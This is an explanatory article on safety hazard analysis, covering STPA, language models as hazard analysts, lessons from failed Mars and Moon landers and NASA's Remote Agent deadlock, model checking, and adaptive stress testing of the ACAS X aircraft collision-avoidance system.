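A car can drive through a dark junction while its camera, brakes and software all work as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) for accidents of this sort. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), she traced most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems to unsafe interactions and inadequate control, whereas older methods looked for a broken part. She and John Thomas set out the steps of STPA in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

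The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as the death or injury of anyone at the junction. They then name the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss. In this example, the hazard is that the car is inside the junction while other traffic is crossing.

Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The car's driving software sends commands to the brakes, steering and motor, and receives feedback from the sensors. Staff in a remote centre can send instructions to the software. A signal controller at the roadside switches the traffic lights, which direct the human drivers.

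The analysts then take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four types of unsafe control action. For the command to brake, they might write:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The software does not brake before the junction while another car is crossing |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The software brakes to a halt in the middle of the junction, in the path of crossing traffic |
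| The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The software brakes only after the car has passed the stop line |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The software releases the brakes after one car has crossed, although a second is following |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would cause each unsafe action. For example, the software may fail to brake at a dark traffic signal because it detects signals only by a lit lamp. The map may show the signal, but the software may give more weight to the camera. Or the software may detect that the signal is dark and request instructions from the remote centre, while the staff there are busy with other cars because one power cut has darkened many junctions at once. From these scenarios, the analysts derive constraints that the design must satisfy. One might be that the car must stop at the line and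 give way whenever the map shows a signal and the camera finds no lit lamp.

The four types lead only to "the software does not brake", and an analyst still has to think of a power cut that leaves the signal dark. The main advantage of this method over an ordinary discussion is that "why might the software believe there is no signal here?" is easier to answer than "what could go wrong?" The diagram also draws attention to the remote staff, whom an engineer working on the camera would have had no reason to consider.

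STPA takes effort, but it doesn't always require nine people working for a year. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that companies developing advanced AI systems start with one or two people and a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in HAZOP and STPA is filling in large tables of text, so researchers soon tried giving it to language models. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to an electricity demand management system. They varied the prompts, the complexity of the input and how people worked with the model, and concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to use without human intervention. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*,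 Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated as much as they could of a hazard analysis for autonomous vehicles, and still found expert review crucial.

Later studies mostly reached similar conclusions. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and a second method on their own. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, although ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) calls for better prompts, training on specialised material and better reasoning to make the results more reliable and practical.

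Tetteh and colleagues ran one of the larger comparisons. They built a tool in which ordinary software controls the structure of the analysis and a language model supplies the content. The model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. If the controllers have 12 commands between them, for example, the four types of unsafe action produce 48 slots. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a type by accident.

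The researchers gave five models the same descriptions of an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 in between. They repeated the runs with every model except GPT-4o, and the counts varied by 12% or less in 11 of 12 cases. A company that used only one of these four models would usually get lists of similar length, and might not suspect that another model's list would be much longer or shorter. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

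It is unclear how much better the longer list is. Nobody checked how many of the 183 items were correct, important or different from one another, and no safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison. The authors call this lack of an expert baseline the most consequential gap in their validation. They used a keyword search to look for 21 signs of good analytical practice and found an average of 11.7 in Claude Sonnet 4's work and 5.3 in GPT-4o's, but a longer text has more chances to contain a keyword. When the authors had a language model judge a related set of analyses, its judgments agreed only moderately with the keyword search (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

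The analysis can also be incomplete even when every slot is filled. DeepSeek V3 gave incomplete answers for eight slots, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". It logged the fallback, so a careful reader could find those slots, but a count of filled slots would not show the problem. The tool also goes straight from unsafe control actions to constraints, without listing the scenarios that might cause those actions. In the dark junction example, an analyst is most likely to think of a power cut while working out those scenarios.

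Instructions made a large difference in another of their tests. The researchers wrote 20 requests that tried to provoke specific faults, such as an invented safety standard or a missing type of unsafe action, and scored 300 answers from 0 to 2. With no special instructions, the average score was 1.03 and 10% of the answers were fully safe. With 21 detailed rules for hazard analysis, the average was 1.85 and 80% were fully safe. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The scores measure whether the answers followed the researchers' definition of good practice, not whether they identified the most important hazards.

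Experts' lists are not a perfect standard either. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model decide which hazards could lead to which losses in five examples from the *STPA Handbook*, 75 pairs in all. For a radiation therapy system, the model found every link in the handbook, but it also proposed many others, which counted as errors. On closer inspection, the researchers found that the handbook's examples were missing several links. For example, the handbook had not linked unnecessary radiation exposure of a nonpatient to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". Some of the links counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

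The clearest advantage of language models is their low cost. All the experiments by Tetteh and colleagues together used tens of dollars' worth of model time. For that money, an engineer could get a first hazard list before the design is fixed and repeat the analysis after every change. The engineer must then review the results, and Bainbridge, writing about plant operators, observed that people are poor at checking work that is usually right. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. An engineer who writes their own list before reading the model's would at least have something to compare it with.

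### How much two lists overlap

Two independent teams that analyse the same system and write nearly the same list may still have missed many hazards. Zendel and colleagues could have tested whether similar lists are nearly complete, because several people worked on each location before they merged their results. But they published only the merged list, without saying how many entries each person had found.

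With those numbers, anyone could roughly estimate how many hazards are missing, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards and a second team finds 50, of which 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 100. The teams have found 80 different hazards between them, so about 20 remain. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of shared entries.

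The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Teams with the same training and the same diagram tend to find and miss the same hazards. If their lists shared 45 entries, the formula would give a total of about 67 hazards. The teams would have found 65 of these, so their combined list would look almost complete, however many hazards lay outside the diagram. Similar lists are therefore weak evidence of completeness, though a large difference between them is strong evidence that both have gaps.

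Tetteh and colleagues measured overlap between language models and found that the result depends heavily on the definition of a match. Their tool first compared the labels of items, and it reported total disagreement when two models had used different names for the same controllers. They replaced this with a comparison of words, which divides the number of words two items share by the number of distinct words across the two, and accepts a match above 0.4. For example, "Car fails to brake at dark junction" and "vehicle does not brake when signal is dark" share only "brake" and "dark" out of seven distinct words, leaving out small words such as "at" and "not". Their score is 2/7, or about 0.29, so the tool would count one hazard as two.

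A third measure, which uses a small language model to compare meanings, raised the match rates by 43 to 61 percentage points. The lists in that test came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from the same company, and the authors treat the higher rates as an upper bound. An engineer therefore learns very little from reading that two lists overlap by a third or by four-fifths without knowing which measure was used.

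Human analysts also interpret and describe hazards differently. The 2017 checklist for stereo vision needed agreed descriptions because experts interpreted its general entries differently, and even with those descriptions they disagreed about some of the images. Two teams could describe the same danger so differently that nobody notices it is the same, or use the same words for different dangers.

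### What lies outside the model

Guide words and control diagrams make analysts examine every part of their model, even the dull parts, but do not help them find parts they left out. The model behind CV-HAZOP begins with a light source and ends with an algorithm, and contains no traffic rules. In the 2017 checklist, the entry for "no light source" describes a nearly black image. When a traffic signal is dead on a sunny day, the camera loses no information, but the car can still draw the wrong conclusion from the image. An analyst who included the signal and its meaning in the model would find this failure with the first guide word on the list.

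Language models depend on the description in a similar way. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself and checked the result for eight principles specific to AI tools, such as keeping a record of every call to the model. With a 227-word description, the analyses from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three of the eight principles. With a 490-word description of exactly the same components, they covered all eight. A 66-word description gave four, so length alone does not explain the result. Tetteh and colleagues note that the analyses could not raise points about parts that the description did not mention.

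A language model has read about many other systems, however, and might supply what the description lacks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analysed a tool that reviews changes to computer code. Its description did not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, but the analysis still required the tool to treat changes from outside as untrusted data. The instructions to both models already included resistance to prompt injection as one of the eight principles, which makes this result less impressive. But models given the same instructions did not apply these principles to an emergency brake or an infusion pump, so the models did more than repeat them. A fairer test would remove the principles from the instructions and ask the models about a system whose accidents are already on record.

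Of the four kinds of omission, HAZOP and STPA help most with events nobody had thought of and variants of familiar ones, since guide words such as "less", "late" and "part of" turn one scenario into several. They help much less with combinations, because analysts normally consider one deviation at a time. When the 2017 team could choose between several images for an entry, they preferred one that showed a single hazard. The 947 entries of CV-HAZOP would give 447,931 pairs, far more than any committee could discuss. Software that searches a simulator for failures can try many more combinations than a committee can, provided the simulator includes the relevant features. STPA does better with interactions between controllers, such as a car and its remote staff, because both appear in one diagram. But it would not have predicted the damage on Qantas 32, because a control diagram does not show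 where the wires run.

Hazard lists can also omit scenarios that somebody thought of and ruled out. Six experts removed 552 entries from the first stereo vision checklist, and the 2017 team dropped some as too extreme for indoor scenes and road driving. Most of these decisions were surely sensible, since few cars will meet a house-sized concave mirror. But they depend on where the designers expect the system to operate, so a team that moves the software to a new city or vehicle should review the discarded entries first. Zendel and colleagues also planned to add hazards found in testing and use. The checklist had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later work on it.

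## Spacecraft acting without an operator

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. Mars Polar Lander, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed for NASA, reached Mars in December 1999. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), its descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground was to take about five and a half minutes. Even with the planets at their closest, a controller who saw a problem at the start of the descent could not have sent a reply that arrived before the landing. Landers have therefore had to handle abnormal scenarios without an operator for decades, and investigators have published detailed reports on several that failed.

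### Fault protection and safe mode

Most spacecraft carry out a timed list of commands that people on Earth have written and checked. They also have *fault protection*, software that compares readings with limits and starts a prepared response when a reading falls outside them. Mars Polar Lander's main radio, for example, drew about 250 milliamps when it was only receiving. If the current dropped below 200, the software would switch to the spare radio.

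When a spacecraft has no specific response to a problem, it usually goes into *safe mode*. It turns off equipment it can do without, points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps a radio link open and waits for instructions. This is a good fallback for a craft between planets, because there is nothing nearby to hit and engineers can take days to work out what went wrong. It is less suitable for a car, for which stopping can be dangerous, or for a lander descending by parachute, which cannot stop.

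Fault protection can also contain mistakes. Mars Polar Lander was supposed to switch to its spare receiver if it received nothing from Earth for a set time after landing. After the lander was lost, JPL found that the timer would not start until the lander had received a command, so it would never have switched away from a receiver that broke during the descent. In tests that covered the landing, engineers had always sent commands after touchdown, which hid the error.

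### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal at 1,500 metres

That error probably did not destroy the lander. Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent and nobody heard from it again, so JPL's review board could not rule out every other cause. But the board had little doubt that the engines shut down too early.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. The probable sequence was as follows:

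1. The legs unfold, and the jolt makes at least one sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. It gets two positive readings in a row and records a touchdown for that leg.
3. The sensor returns to normal, but the software does not erase the record.
4. At 40 metres, the software looks for faulty sensors that are still signalling contact. It finds none.
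5. The software now acts on the old record and shuts down the engines.
6. The lander falls the last 40 metres and hits the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 km/h.

One line of code to reset the record would have prevented this, and engineers added it to the next lander's software. They unfolded that lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time one leg gave a false signal of at least 25 milliseconds. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more produces two positive readings in a row.

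The designers had tried to guard against false signals by requiring that the software not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, a figure they later raised to 40. But this requirement didn't mention false signals, and it did not appear in the more detailed specification that the programmers used. Another requirement, based on trouble in earlier missions, made the software start reading the sensors long before it needed them, to keep the processor's workload constant.

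The project had several chances to find the mistake. A test in June 1997 showed the false signal, but two weeks later the programmers reviewed their code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998, a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running. The sensors were miswired because of an error in a drawing, so the software received no signal. The team corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again.

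Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts drew up a fault tree that included a false touchdown signal. They accepted the manufacturer's description of the software and had no further concerns. The mistake emerged only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early and let go, and the software still shut down the engines.

Testers had tried a sensor that was permanently on, which the software correctly ignored, but they missed the variant in which the sensor came on briefly. Applying the guide word "early" to the touchdown signal would have led the team to consider a premature signal, as the fault tree already did, but somebody still had to check how the code would handle one. A pilot would have ignored a touchdown light at 1,500 metres but could not have cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of the real touchdown, so the shutdown had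 to be automatic.

### Schiaparelli: a height below the ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent Schiaparelli to Mars in 2016 to practise landing there. It transmitted data during most of its descent, so investigators could reconstruct the descent in detail. In *ExoMars 2016*, ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), traced the loss of the lander to a moment when it turned faster than its rotation sensor could measure.

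Schiaparelli tracked its orientation by measuring its rate of turn and adding up the rotation over time. When its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung back and forth about two and a half times a second. The sensor reached its limit and set a flag. While the flag was set, the software computed the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction at the highest rate the sensor could measure. This produced an error of about 165 degrees, so the computer calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

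The engineers believed that the flag would stay set for only 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate that had appeared in simulations before the flight, that would add an error of just over 2 degrees. Over 1.1 seconds, the same rate would add 165 degrees.

Schiaparelli descended normally on its parachute for over a minute despite the error. Then the computer began to use the radar, which measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To get the height, the computer multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres, for example, gives a height of −3.6 kilometres.

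A check found that the radar and the computer's own estimates disagreed. The designers knew the lander could not land without the radar, so the software was set to use it anyway after five seconds. They had assumed that any disagreement would come from a fault in the radar, and had not allowed for an error in the computer's estimate of the tilt.

The lander then dropped its parachute because its calculated height was below the limit for release. The software would turn off the thrusters when the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy fell below a set value. At the calculated height of −3.6 kilometres, the potential energy on Mars is about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at 100 metres per second, the kinetic energy is only 5,000 joules per kilogram, so the sum was far below any sensible limit. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired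 for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander switched on its ground systems as if it had landed. It was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

The swinging was foreseeable. NASA specialists ran their own parachute model for the inquiry and found many cases in which the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit. ESA's simulator left out the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speeds. The project had tested its design on many simulated descents with random variations, but all of them used the same parachute model. After the supplier delivered the sensor, nobody tested how it behaved at its limit. Tolker-Nielsen adds that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and the other weaknesses might then never have been found.

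Schiaparelli's designers missed one scenario entirely and a variant of another. They never considered that the sensor reaching its limit could endanger the landing, and their plan for a disagreement between the radar and the other instruments covered only a faulty radar. A HAZOP team could have found the first problem by applying "more" to the rotation rate and the second by applying "reverse" to the height. A pilot on board would have had more than a minute to see that the lander was the right way up.

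### Checks for impossible readings

Tolker-Nielsen recommended that future landers check their readings against simple facts. For instance, a lander's height cannot be negative, and it cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. The software also needs a set response for when a check fails. The inquiry board thought Schiaparelli might still have landed if its software had used the radar to work out the lander's tilt.

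Software checks for faulty sensors can fail in situations their designers did not expect. In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander. By the company's account, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. The radar correctly measured the sudden increase in height, but the software treated it as a sensor fault and ignored the radar from then on. The lander slowed for touchdown while still about 5 kilometres above the surface, ran out of fuel and fell.

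Schiaparelli's software used a wrong estimate after a check had failed, whereas the Moon lander's software rejected a correct height reading. The company had changed the landing site after its main design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. A limit on sudden changes in height makes sense only if engineers check it against the terrain the lander will cross.

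### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

The landers followed fixed sequences. In May 1999, NASA tried out software that could make its own plans. *Remote Agent* took control of several systems on Deep Space 1, a probe that was testing new technology on its way to an asteroid. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that controllers could give it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine 90% of the time, without writing out each command. It had three main parts:

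- The planner turned goals into a schedule. It used a model of the spacecraft that included facts such as "the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it", so it would add a turn to the schedule if the camera was pointing elsewhere.
- The executive broke the schedule down into commands and ran several tasks at once. If a device had to stay on for an hour and went off, the executive would try to turn it back on.
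- The fault-diagnosis component, called Livingstone, compared the commands and sensor readings with models of the spacecraft's parts. It looked for a combination of working and broken parts that would explain the readings, and then suggested a repair or a way round the problem.

For more serious faults, the executive could put the spacecraft into a safe configuration and request a new schedule from the planner, so Remote Agent could respond with a sequence of commands that nobody had written in advance. But its designers still had to describe the spacecraft in the models and make sure the three parts worked together.

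The team testing the Remote Agent could not test every situation. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that they managed only 10 tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems, which other teams also needed. They started with two basic scenarios, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days, and varied the goals, the timing and severity of the faults, and the responses of the other flight software. They ran many of these variations on simple simulators, the fastest of which ran seven times faster than real time. They tried the most likely abnormal scenarios on a more realistic system, and used the most realistic systems mostly to test normal operation.

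This was a reasonable way to use scarce equipment, and it helped the team fix 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. But problems that depended on the exact timing of the real system had few chances to appear.

Remote Agent took control on a Monday morning. It had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives when, early on Tuesday, controllers saw that it had not carried out a command as expected. The executive had stopped, although the spacecraft was healthy. Livingstone could not help, because its models described the spacecraft's equipment and it relied on the executive to carry out repairs. People on the ground collected data from the stuck program and found the cause by late that afternoon. A new six-hour scenario on Friday met the remaining objectives. JPL reported that, over the whole experiment, Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults.

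The engineers also wrote a correction but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the fault was very unlikely to happen again. They had time for this work because Deep Space 1 was cruising through empty space, whereas the same fault during a landing could have destroyed it.

### Two tasks waiting for each other

The executive had stopped because of a *deadlock*, in which two tasks each wait for something that only the other can provide. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstructed the error. In simplified form, with tasks A and B:

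1. A checks whether B has sent a new signal and finds none, so it decides to sleep until one arrives.
2. B sends a signal before A has gone to sleep.
3. A goes to sleep anyway, because it has already done its check.
4. B waits for a signal from A, which A will send only after it wakes up.

If B's signal arrives slightly earlier or later, the program works. Programmers can prevent the error by making the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt. The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed, or in thousands of runs on ground systems. Each task worked correctly and the signal was an ordinary one, but no tester had planned this order of events, so this was an omission by combination.

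Engineers can search for such errors with *model checking*. They write a simplified model of the program and state a property that must always hold, such as "no task waits forever". A tool then explores every state the model can reach, under every order in which the tasks can take their steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. An ordinary test follows one of these, and the tester usually can't control which. If the model checker finds a violation, it prints the steps that led to it.

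In 1997, two years before the flight, a NASA group used a model checker called SPIN on another part of the executive. This part let tasks reserve equipment, so that one task could not turn off a camera while another was using it. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, but SPIN could explore its states (up to 200,000) in 20 seconds or less. It found five errors, four of which depended on the order in which tasks ran. The developers agreed that testing would probably not have found them.

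One of the four errors had the same pattern as the error in flight. A monitoring task checked for changes, found none and went to sleep, missing a change that arrived between the check and the sleep. The group recommended closing this gap. But after the 1997 check ended, programmers repeated the mistake in new code, which later failed in flight. Nobody extended the check to the new code, because the group was meant to evaluate the method and lacked the resources to check the whole program.

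After the flight, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error in a weekend without help from the team that had already diagnosed it. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled these lines, and the model checker found the deadlock on Sunday morning. The test was not entirely fair, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The earlier result is better evidence for model checking, because nobody then knew which errors to look for.

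### Testing scenarios and checking states

Testing each part separately would not have prevented these failures. Mars Polar Lander's leg engineers saw the false signal and its programmers met their written specification, but nobody repeated the one test that would have checked the legs and software together. Deep Space 1 did undergo whole-system tests, but the dangerous order of events did not occur in them.

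A model checker can find some failures without anyone thinking of their cause. The touchdown software on Mars Polar Lander used six two-valued variables for each leg, which gives at most 64 combinations per leg. Engineers could have let the modelled sensor switch on and off at any time and required that the engines stop only if a sensor was signalling contact at that moment. The checker would have found that an old touchdown record could stop the engines, even if the model left out the fact that unfolding a leg could jolt a sensor.

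Someone still has to write the right property, and the model may leave out details that matter. Havelund and colleagues simplified most of the 1997 code informally and acknowledged that they might have removed errors in doing so. The method is also harder to use on physical motion, which has far more possible states than a few two-valued variables. If engineers had modelled Schiaparelli with the parachute motion they expected, the rotation sensor would have stayed within its limits in the model, and the tool would have found no error.

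## Searching for failures in simulation: the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

Two aircraft approaching each other can have endless combinations of height, speed and direction, so a model checker can't explore every state as it can for a small program. Engineers usually test systems with so many possible states in a simulator, and they can use an algorithm to steer the simulation towards failures. Researchers did this with the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. These instructions typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, so pilots have little time to check them.

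### How ACAS X chooses an instruction

Flight plans and air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and an on-board collision-avoidance system is the last resort. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that the United States required these systems on large aircraft after two mid-air collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. Collisions between jet airliners and other aircraft have since fallen to about one in 650 million flight hours.

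The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules that experts wrote. It assumes both aircraft will continue at a constant velocity and calculates how close they will come. If that is too close, it calculates the effect of a climb and a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then chooses the gentlest instruction that gives enough separation. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions. But it produces many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the rest.

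ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a large table that gives the expected penalty for every possible instruction in each situation. A situation combines the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until they are close horizontally. The designers set a very high penalty for a collision and lower ones for issuing an alert or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft meet, using the probabilities of different movements to calculate the expected penalties at each earlier time step. In flight, ACAS X estimates how likely it is to be in each situation, weights the penalties by those probabilities, and gives the instruction with the lowest average penalty.

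The designers choose the costs and probabilities, but nobody writes the individual decisions. In a simplified version of the table, the best choice just before an unavoidable collision is to give no instruction, because an alert has a cost and can no longer help. This is sensible given the costs, but an engineer might not expect it. Engineers have to test the table to find out where it leads to a bad outcome.

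### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest test is to generate many encounters at random. Researchers used nine months of American radar tracks to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. The model includes links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Researchers draw encounters from this model and count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

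Random simulation needs a huge number of runs to find very rare failures. If the chance of a near collision is one in a billion, a million runs have only about a one in a thousand chance of producing any. Near collisions were less rare in the tests of ACAS X because the simulated aircraft were already close together. In one set of almost six million encounters, the chance of a near collision was about one in 5,700 with ACAS X and one in 4,600 with TCAS. That set included enough near collisions to compare the two systems, but almost all of the computing time was used on encounters that ended safely. Random simulation also doesn't search for the most likely way to fail, which a designer would want to fix first.

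### A reward for likely failures

A group that included Ritchie Lee of NASA and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford introduced *adaptive stress testing* in 2015 to search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours those that lead to higher rewards. Here the program plays against the system under test. At each step, it chooses the *disturbances*, the events in the environment that chance would normally decide. In the ACAS X tests, these were the pilots' manoeuvres when they were not following an instruction.

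The program receives its reward in three ways:

- For each step before the end, it receives log *p*(*x* | *s*), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance *x* in the current situation *s*.
- If the run ends in a near collision, it receives a fixed amount *R*, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −*d*, where *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

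The last rule signals when the program is getting closer to a failure. The logarithms favor likely events over unlikely ones. Since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the failure path with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

Suppose path A leads to a near collision through ten steps, each with a probability of 0.3. The natural logarithm of 0.3 is about −1.2, so the total is −12. Path B has nine of the same steps and also ends in a near collision, but in its tenth step an aircraft suddenly dives. The probability of the dive is 0.0001, whose logarithm is −9.2, so path B's total is −20. The totals differ by 8, so A is *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as B, and the program ranks it higher. On path C, the pilots fly normally, the log-probability is −5, and the aircraft miss each other by 900 feet. If *R* is zero, C scores −905, far below both failures.

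Without the probability term, the program could stop at the first bizarre failure it found. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driver can avoid that crash, and a developer learns little from knowing it is possible. In *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (Stanford HAI, 2022), Anthony Corso, a Stanford researcher who surveyed such tools, says that for a car in a city "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". He describes three increasingly demanding goals for these tools: finding any failure, finding the most likely failures, and estimating the probability of failure. Only two of the nine available tools in his survey went beyond the first goal.

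The researchers could not see inside ACAS X because the American regulator, the FAA, had supplied it as a compiled program. The simulator around it was also complicated, with models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead of setting every disturbance itself. A seed is a number that fixes the "random" choices that follow, so the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. The search could replay an encounter up to a promising moment and then try a different seed. It favoured seeds that had scored well and gave a bonus to those it had seldom tried. For each starting encounter between two aircraft, it ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps.

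### What the search found

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X during its development. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same random seeds, and rewarded the search program when one system failed but the other kept the aircraft apart.

| Search | Starting encounters | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X with two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X with three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
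| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 paths, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 paths, from 22 encounters |

With two aircraft and the same computing time, random simulation found no near collisions. The researchers started with aircraft likely to come close and then searched for the worst that could plausibly follow, so the 18% does not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. The search also does not prove that the other 82 encounters were safe, because the program may have missed possible near collisions.

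Most failures with two aircraft had several causes. In one, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height before the pilot reacted, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot again took time to react, and the aircraft came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. They were also turning towards each other, which left less time. A late reaction, a crossing and a turn are each easy to foresee, but their exact timing made them dangerous together. A committee using guide words would have trouble finding this combination.

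The most important finding involved three aircraft. Each pair exchanges messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. If only one of the three receives contradictory messages, it stays level while the others pass above and below it. The search found encounters in which all three received contradictory messages, so all three got the same instruction and kept closing in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. A controller could solve the problem by assigning each aircraft a different height, but procedures require controllers to stop giving an aircraft instructions to keep it clear of others once they learn it is responding to a collision alert, which would leave only the pilots to notice that the advice was not working.

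The ACAS X and TCAS teams already knew about this problem and were working on it. So the search found a real weakness without help, but this example does not show that it finds weaknesses experts have missed. Lee and colleagues described most of the other failures as very rare in operation. They noted that designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier to guard against sudden dives towards another aircraft, but pilots would then get more alerts in encounters that were safe anyway.

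The comparison with TCAS showed the same trade-off. In one encounter, each aircraft was moving vertically towards the other at more than 70 feet per second, so they would have closed about 700 feet in height during the five seconds before the pilots reacted. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude first. It then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought them back together. TCAS gave no instruction in that encounter, and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, which leaves it less time when aircraft climb or descend very fast.

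TCAS had different problems. In one case, it gave its instructions just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them. Because of the pilots' delays, the aircraft crossed twice more before they came too close. The search found 39% more failure paths for TCAS than for ACAS X. Up to ten paths could come from one starting encounter, and the search deliberately looks for trouble, so this percentage doesn't measure the difference in risk. Large sets of simulated encounters run by MIT Lincoln Laboratory provide better evidence. In these, near collisions were 17% to 54% less likely with ACAS X, and alerts fell by about half. RTCA, which develops aviation standards in the United States, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the search results were part of the case for certification.

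### Counting rare crashes with importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing can find a likely failure, but it does not give the overall chance of failure. Engineers can estimate that chance with *importance sampling*. They make rare, dangerous events more common in the simulation, then correct for this by giving each run a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation.

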